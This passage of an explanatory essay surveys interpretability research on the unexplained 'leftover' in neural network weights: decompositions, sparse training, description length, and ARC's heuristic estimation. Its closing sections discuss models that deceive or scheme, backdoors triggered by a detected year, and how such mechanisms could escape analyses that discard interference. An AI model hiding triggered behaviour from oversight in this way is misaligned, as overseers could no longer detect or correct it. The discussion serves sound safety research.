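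The decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces, and an average of 205 are necessary at each token. Many have a recognisable role. One piece in an attention layer responds to the word "it", another to some forms of "to be", and the two together detect phrases such as "it is". The table gives the loss with different parts removed. Its last column shows how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss.

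| What remains | Loss (nats) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, without the small remainder they fail to cover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary pieces, with the others scaled down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Necessary pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Removing the unnecessary pieces raises the loss by 0.23 nats, so together they contribute something useful on a typical token. If they contributed only useless interference, removing them should leave the loss unchanged or lower it. The model still writes passable text without them, but it loses most of the small improvements that the last stages of training use a lot of compute to achieve.

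The optimiser's results are harder to interpret. It searched for damaging ways to scale down only the "unnecessary" pieces. The model's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83 nats after 20 steps of this search, 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. Guessing evenly among all 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8 nats, so scaling down only these pieces can leave the model far worse than guessing.

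Interference could explain some of this. As in an adversarial attack, the optimiser can keep the small nudges in one direction and remove the rest, so that they no longer cancel. If 10,000 unused pieces each nudge an output by 0.001, the total is usually about 0.1, but it rises to 5 if the optimiser keeps only the half that push the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a valid decomposition of a network in superposition would fail such a test, and that demanding complete robustness would be a mistake.

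But Bushnaq and colleagues also tried to prevent this kind of fine-tuning by making the optimiser use the same scaling for a whole batch of 128 passages. Random nudges that differ from passage to passage should be hard to line up across the whole batch. Systematic flaws in the decomposition are therefore likely part of the reason, and Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much better robustness is achievable. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough, but in a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* they called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale".

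A variant that takes less compute decomposes only part of the network. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey look only for the components that process chosen inputs, such as a single prompt or one kind of code, and leave the rest in one large catch-all component. This may be the practical choice for big models, but the catch-all is still a remainder that the method doesn't break down.

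### Training a network with less to explain

Researchers can also change the network instead of the method of analysis. In November 2025, OpenAI reported training small language models with almost all of their weights fixed at zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned each model to the smallest part that could still do a given task. Many of the circuits they found were simple enough to read connection by connection.

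Sparser models predicted text less well at a given size. Increasing model size reduced this trade-off, but it was still difficult to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Jacob Drori has since found evidence that circuits extracted in this way can be unfaithful to the model they came from. A pruned circuit can perform the task through a mechanism the full model does not use. This is a risk whenever a search tests only whether the task still works with everything else removed, a test that the lookup table of invented pieces would also pass.

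Even a faithful circuit from a sparse model wouldn't show whether the stray connections in an ordinary, dense model have an explanation, because sparse training prevents many such connections from forming.

### Frustration

The opposing view is that some of the leftover has no better description. Gross and colleagues conjectured that there is often no short explanation of why small errors stay small. An informal study from January 2026 borrows the idea of frustration from physics to suggest how training could produce such a leftover even with unlimited, perfectly regular data.

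Three magnets sit at the corners of a triangle. Each points up or down, and each pair has lower energy when its two magnets point in opposite directions. If the first points up and the second down, the third has to match one of them. Of the eight possible arrangements, two have all three pairs pointing the same way, and the other six have exactly one such pair. These six tie for the lowest energy. In a large triangular grid, the number of lowest-energy arrangements grows exponentially with the number of magnets.

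Features in superposition conflict in a similar way, because each pair interferes least at right angles but there are too few dimensions for every pair to be at right angles. The study trained networks to remove noise from lists that contain only two or three ones among many zeros. When a network had more neurons than features, its trained weights took just five values. With 3,072 features and 1,024 neurons, the weights formed similar clusters, but the spread within each cluster looked random.

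According to the study, training fixes early on a coarse pattern of which neurons each feature uses. Almost any random pattern is about as good as any other. Some features overlap more than others by chance, and each weight shifts slightly to compensate. Many small compensations add up to something like a bell curve. Further training can't remove these shifts, because they minimise the loss for that pattern.

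This could plausibly produce noise that training cannot remove, but the noise may still have a short description. A given coarse pattern usually has only one best set of fine adjustments, so anyone who knows the pattern could calculate them with what amounts to a small training run. If 5% of the weights were nonzero, for example, listing their positions and signs would take about a third of a bit per weight, compared with the 16 or 32 bits computers normally use to store one. Only the coarse pattern would lack a shorter description.

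Even the pattern may not be fully random. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, deliberately spaced codewords worked clearly better than random ones. According to the frustration study, its networks probably have further structure too, since the outer clusters did not follow a bell curve and may contain two kinds of weight. That study covers one task, with an activation function and a loss chosen to suit the theory.

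### When does absorbing the noise count?

With enough components, a decomposition can absorb anything, including truly random numbers. The description has to include the components themselves, just as the description of a diagonalized random matrix has to include the change of basis.

Under the principle of minimum description length, the cost of an explanation is

bits for the components + bits to say which ones each input uses + bits for the remaining error.

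A new component absorbs noise in a meaningful sense only if it lowers the total number of bits needed to describe the components and whatever remains. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, the largest rank-one piece takes 2,000 numbers to describe, or 32,000 bits at 16 bits each. Removing it reduces the sum of the squared entries by only about 0.4%. The million remaining entries are then slightly smaller and each take about 0.003 fewer bits, which saves roughly 2,900 bits in total. Describing the piece therefore takes about 11 times as many bits as it saves. Removing pieces until nothing is left would take 1,000 pieces, or two million numbers, to describe a matrix of one million numbers.

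The integral passes this test easily. Each neuron has 59 input strengths, one for each number, and 59 output weights, one for each answer. The explanation replaces these 118 values with a frequency, a phase and a width, and still captures most of the variation. The doubled frequency is also worth including, because a rule gives its frequency and phase, so only its size needs listing. The fourth-largest component has no such rule. Any list of 59 values, even a random one, is the sum of a constant and 29 waves, each with its own size and phase. Listing one of these waves therefore takes about as many values as it replaces, so moving the fourth-largest component out of the leftover gains little unless it is much larger than the components below it.

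Goodfire's language-model decomposition is not clearly shorter than the original weights, and it reproduces them with a slight loss. The matrices it covers contain about 28 million numbers. Judging by the sizes of those matrices, the roughly 10,000 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million, depending on which matrices they belong to. The description is much shorter for individual inputs, where 205 pieces contain only 1% to 3% as many numbers as the full matrices.

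Bushnaq and colleagues use description length to group pieces into larger components. But they leave out the bits needed to describe the dictionary (the list of pieces itself), because it is described only once and its length becomes negligible over a large enough dataset. That is reasonable if the dictionary stays the same size as the data grow. If it can grow too, the lookup table gives a shorter description by this measure. Naming 205 pieces out of 10,000 takes about 2,700 bits per token, whereas naming one entry in a table of a billion takes 30.

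Their method partly guards against this because it tests the pieces in combination. When they allowed the decomposition up to four times as many pieces, the number in use did not increase. In the transcoders they trained for comparison, features kept splitting into narrower ones as the dictionaries grew.

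## What can be assured about a network whose leftover has no known structure?

People have to decide whether to rely on networks that nobody has fully decomposed. Running a network on random inputs usually shows how it typically behaves, but won't reveal failures that occur once in a billion inputs. A claim about every input needs a proof, and small unexplained terms can easily make that proof fail. Researchers have proposed removing these terms, making them regular, or estimating their effect without assuming the worst case.

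### Removing the noise or making it regular

Gross's two kinds of noise need different remedies. For noise that does nothing anywhere in the network, it is further training, and Gross told Filan that he was advising projects that try this. Even partial success would help a proof greatly. The leftover in the Max-of-K network is a product of four matrices, so halving the entries of each would make it 16 times smaller. The limit of 43 on its spread, calculated from the largest singular values, would fall to 2.7, which is less than half the effect of raising a number by 1.

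This doesn't work for noise that is a side effect of useful circuits. Eliminating that noise completely requires dropping features or adding dimensions.

For this second kind, Gross suggests derandomisation, which replaces random choices that usually work with systematic ones that always do. His example is a set of random vectors in a high-dimensional space, which are almost certainly nearly perpendicular to one another. Confirming this means checking every pair, and he says a much faster check would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

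A systematic set comes with a limit on its overlaps. One example, which is not from Gross, starts with the 256 coordinate axes and adds 256 mutually perpendicular vectors whose entries are all +1/16 or −1/16. Each added vector overlaps every axis by exactly 1/16, ignoring the sign. A classical construction called a Kerdock set extends this pattern to 129 groups of 256 perpendicular vectors, where any two vectors from different groups also overlap by 1/16. Sixteen of these groups give 4,096 directions.

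| | Random directions | Systematic directions |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square overlap | 0.0625 | 0.0605 |
| Largest overlap | About 0.32 | 0.0625 |
| Pairs to check | 8.4 million | None |
| Active features a simple proof can handle | 2 | 8 |

The last row assumes that features are either off or active at strength 1, and that the proof uses only the largest overlap. With eight active features in the systematic set, every active feature reads at least 0.56 (1 − 7/16) and every inactive one at most 0.5 (8/16), so a threshold between these values separates active from inactive features for every combination. The average overlap is almost the same in both sets, so the systematic set's advantage comes from eliminating extreme overlaps.

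Training has already set a network's directions, so using the systematic set would require rearranging the network or training it with that set from the start. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's toy network, deliberately spaced codewords did as well as the learned ones when the rest of the description was equally simple. But in networks trained on text, overlaps between correlated words such as "December" and "Christmas" are useful, and a systematic design would lose that benefit unless it accounted for the correlations.

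### Presuming independence

The main alternative to proof is a heuristic argument. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes arguments that treat quantities as independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. A later argument can overturn the conclusion, which can't happen with a valid proof.

Mathematicians already reason this way about unproved claims. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions a heuristic argument for Fermat's Last Theorem that Erdős and Ulam published in 1971, decades before the proof. This practice is hard to turn into general rules. Christiano and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a procedure that accepts sound heuristic arguments but not spurious ones.

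Suppose a network's leftover adds n small terms to an output, each equal to +e or −e. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and the total has size ne. If the terms are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the typical total is √n × e. This is because the square of the sum consists of n squares, each equal to e², plus products of different terms, which average zero, so the squared sum averages ne². With 10,000 terms of size 0.01, the worst case is 100, and the typical total under these assumptions is 1.

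Now suppose that all the terms depend slightly on a hidden switch. When the switch is up, each term is positive 55% of the time, and when it is down, each is negative 55% of the time. The correlation between any two terms, ρ, is then only 0.01. Noticing it in a single pair would take roughly 10,000 observations. But there are about 50 million pairs, and the typical total becomes

e√(n + n(n − 1)ρ) ≈ 10.

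A correlation that is almost undetectable in any one pair has made the total ten times larger than the estimate. Anyone who discovers the switch can easily make a better estimate, which is about +10 when the switch is up and −10 when it is down, give or take 1.

A few runs of the network would reveal this mistake but miss a correlation that appears only in rare circumstances. *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers a detector that labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. If each condition holds once in a million inputs and the three are independent, all three hold once in 10¹⁸ inputs. This estimate takes about three million samples, whereas observing the event directly would take about 10¹⁸. However, if one hidden cause triggers all three conditions once in ten million inputs, the estimate is too low by a factor of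 100 billion, and the three million samples would probably include no such case.

A leftover that really has no structure is the easy case for a heuristic argument, because the presumption of independence is then correct. The argument could fail if the leftover has structure that nobody has found.

### Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights

ARC has turned this idea into a measurable goal, the matching sampling principle. ARC conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of a network's structure, an algorithm can use the weights to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling can with the same amount of computation. The explanation doesn't have to make sense to a person and could be as large as the network.

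The post illustrates the difference between structure and randomness with a circuit that reads 100 bits. A simple heuristic predicts that the circuit will output 1 half the time, but the actual rate is only 49%. This could be because several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which makes them correlated, and an explanation can include this fact. It could also be that only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. In that case there is nothing more to explain, and the algorithm has to work through the combinations.

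ARC's most complete results are for networks with random weights, which have no learned structure. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of neuron layers. The algorithm takes the weights of a particular network and estimates its average output over random inputs, without running the network on any of them.

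The algorithm passes a summary of the activations from layer to layer, made up of statistics of increasing order called cumulants. The first order gives averages, and the second gives variances and covariances. Higher orders describe correlations among three or more neurons and other departures from a bell curve. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to a chosen order and treats most of the rest as negligible, which is a form of the presumption of independence. With random weights, this approximation becomes more accurate as the layers get wider. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, sampling takes longer than the algorithm by a factor proportional to the width.

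They also tested the algorithm on networks with 256 neurons per layer.

| Hidden layers | Best versions compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse when tracking fourth-order cumulants |

The advantage was larger for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. With the same amount of computation, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for any event rarer than about one in 5,700.

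These are averages over random networks, so they don't guarantee a good estimate for any particular one. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also reports that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling in practice, because the researchers counted arithmetic operations and made little effort to optimise for hardware.

Depth is the main weakness. When ARC opened a contest in 2026 for better estimates on random networks with eight hidden layers, it acknowledged that its own methods break down as networks get deeper. One contestant, skye_nygaard (2026), took the derandomising approach in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, replacing random inputs with a fixed, systematic set of directions. The entry scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling, though part of the gain came from faster matrix multiplication.

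### Why trained networks are harder

Training can make a few specific high-order correlations important, and the algorithm for random networks would discard them. Wu and colleagues suggest dividing the weights into a structured part, which training selected for low loss, and a random part. They leave the details to future work.

Even tiny trained networks are difficult to analyze. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, several of which find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a list of two numbers, a network with ten parameters is wrong about once in 13,000 inputs, and the researchers calculated this rate from the weights in a few operations. On a network with 32 parameters, they roughly matched sampling.

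The researchers did not manage it for a network with 432 parameters, which takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what five of its 16 hidden neurons do. For instance, one approximately tracks the largest number so far. Most of the others have denser connections, and the researchers had no good way to account for the errors in their approximations. In August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described matching sampling on models of this size as surprisingly difficult.

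Some methods can estimate how often rare events happen in trained language models, but the best of them still run the model. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares ways to estimate how often a small transformer will produce a particular unlikely token. Extrapolating from the model's activations beat plain sampling. Importance sampling, which samples more of the inputs that make the token likely and then corrects for the bias, did better still.

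A more basic obstacle is that structure can be present but impossible to detect, as in the pseudorandom matrix generated by a short program. Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, points out that most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, no efficient analysis of the finished network would reveal its structure. ARC therefore wants to monitor training and record structure as it forms.

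Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) says ARC's programme rests on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he puts at less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

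### Sampling the leftover and adding noise

A less ambitious option is to examine a random selection of the leftover's entries. In the interview, Filan suggested calculating only a few entries of the product of the leftover matrices. Gross called this a great approach and said he had been looking for someone to work on it. The method doesn't assume that the weights are random, because the randomness comes from the choice of entries.

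Random sampling can establish that most entries are small. If 3,000 randomly chosen entries are all small, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the entries are large. But a model with 50,000 tokens has an attention table of 2.5 billion entries, so up to 2.5 million large ones could remain, and any of them might greatly affect how the model handles the two tokens it connects. The results also have to be combined across paths through the network, and Gross noted that some paths share matrices, so their errors may not be independent.

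Another proposal, from an online discussion of the Max-of-K proofs, is to add random noise to every neuron during training and use. The noise would drown out any weaker mechanism, so researchers could safely treat a leftover smaller than the noise as structureless. The proposal did not include an experiment.

A network whose leftover has no known structure would probably need a stricter threshold. Suppose a signal is spread over 1,000 neurons and is only a tenth as strong as the noise in each. A later neuron that adds them up collects 100 units of signal and only about 32 units of noise, because the noise partly cancels, so the signal is clearly readable. Added noise limits how much information a path can carry, but a faint pattern across many neurons can still get through.

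One possibility raised in the same discussion is to use the altered network from a random replacement test in place of the original. If it performs as well as the original, people can rely on a network whose leftover is known to be random. Gross favours combining proofs for the structured parts of a network with heuristic or sampling arguments for whatever seems random.

| Method | What it can assure | What can go wrong |
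|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every input it covers | The bound may be too weak to be useful |
| Random test inputs | Typical behaviour | Rare failures, or a change in the inputs |
| Heuristic estimate from weights | Typical behaviour and the rate of rare failures, if its assumptions hold | An unnoticed correlation |
| Random entries of the leftover | Most entries are small | A few large entries |
| Noise added during use | Weak signals in single neurons have little effect | Weak signals spread over many neurons |

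### Can safety research ignore interference?

Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore interference weights when they study alignment, meaning whether a model's goals and behaviour are what people intend. They are not fully convinced, and they say the claim "warrants serious scrutiny". They suspect that whether anyone can analyse a whole model, instead of explaining one output at a time, may depend on whether the claim is true.

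The argument for their view is that interference is an accident of limited space. A model that deceives people needs a mechanism for doing so, and if training produced that mechanism because it was useful, it should appear among the real weights. It is unlikely to be found in stray connections that training would remove if the network had more room.

The main objection is that small terms which are harmless on average can do damage when someone chooses the input. In the earlier example, 10,000 independent terms of size 0.01 have a typical total of 1. The worst of a million random inputs would raise that to only about 5. An attacker who knows the weights and can align a tenth of the terms gets about 10, and aligning them all gives 100. In toy networks, adversarial examples already exploit overlapping features in this way, and they can transfer to other networks.

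Optimisation can find inputs that line up a network's interference even without an attacker, so this is not only a security problem. If one model is trained to produce answers that a second model scores, training rewards whatever raises the score, including answers that happen to line up the second model's interference. An average over ordinary inputs would then be a poor guide to the inputs that the scoring model receives.

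The loss-based definition of interference also has a problem. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A connection used only then would not affect the loss on any text without the trigger, so the definition would count it as interference, and an analysis restricted to real weights would leave it out. Such a connection might arise as a side effect of something useful, or because someone tampered with the training.

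*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a similar difficulty for heuristic explanations. An explanation has to cover scheming even if scheming doesn't affect the model's performance in training, yet it can't feasibly cover everything else that has no effect. In a 2026 reply, Christiano wrote that ARC now had much clearer answers to most of the questions raised there, but that these answers were also bolder and might not be more comforting.

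To test this problem with the definition of interference, researchers could train a small language model to change its behaviour when its input contains a known trigger. They could then score the model's connections on text that never contains the trigger and remove those that count as interference. If the triggered behaviour disappeared, ignoring interference would have hidden the kind of failure that alignment research is meant to find.
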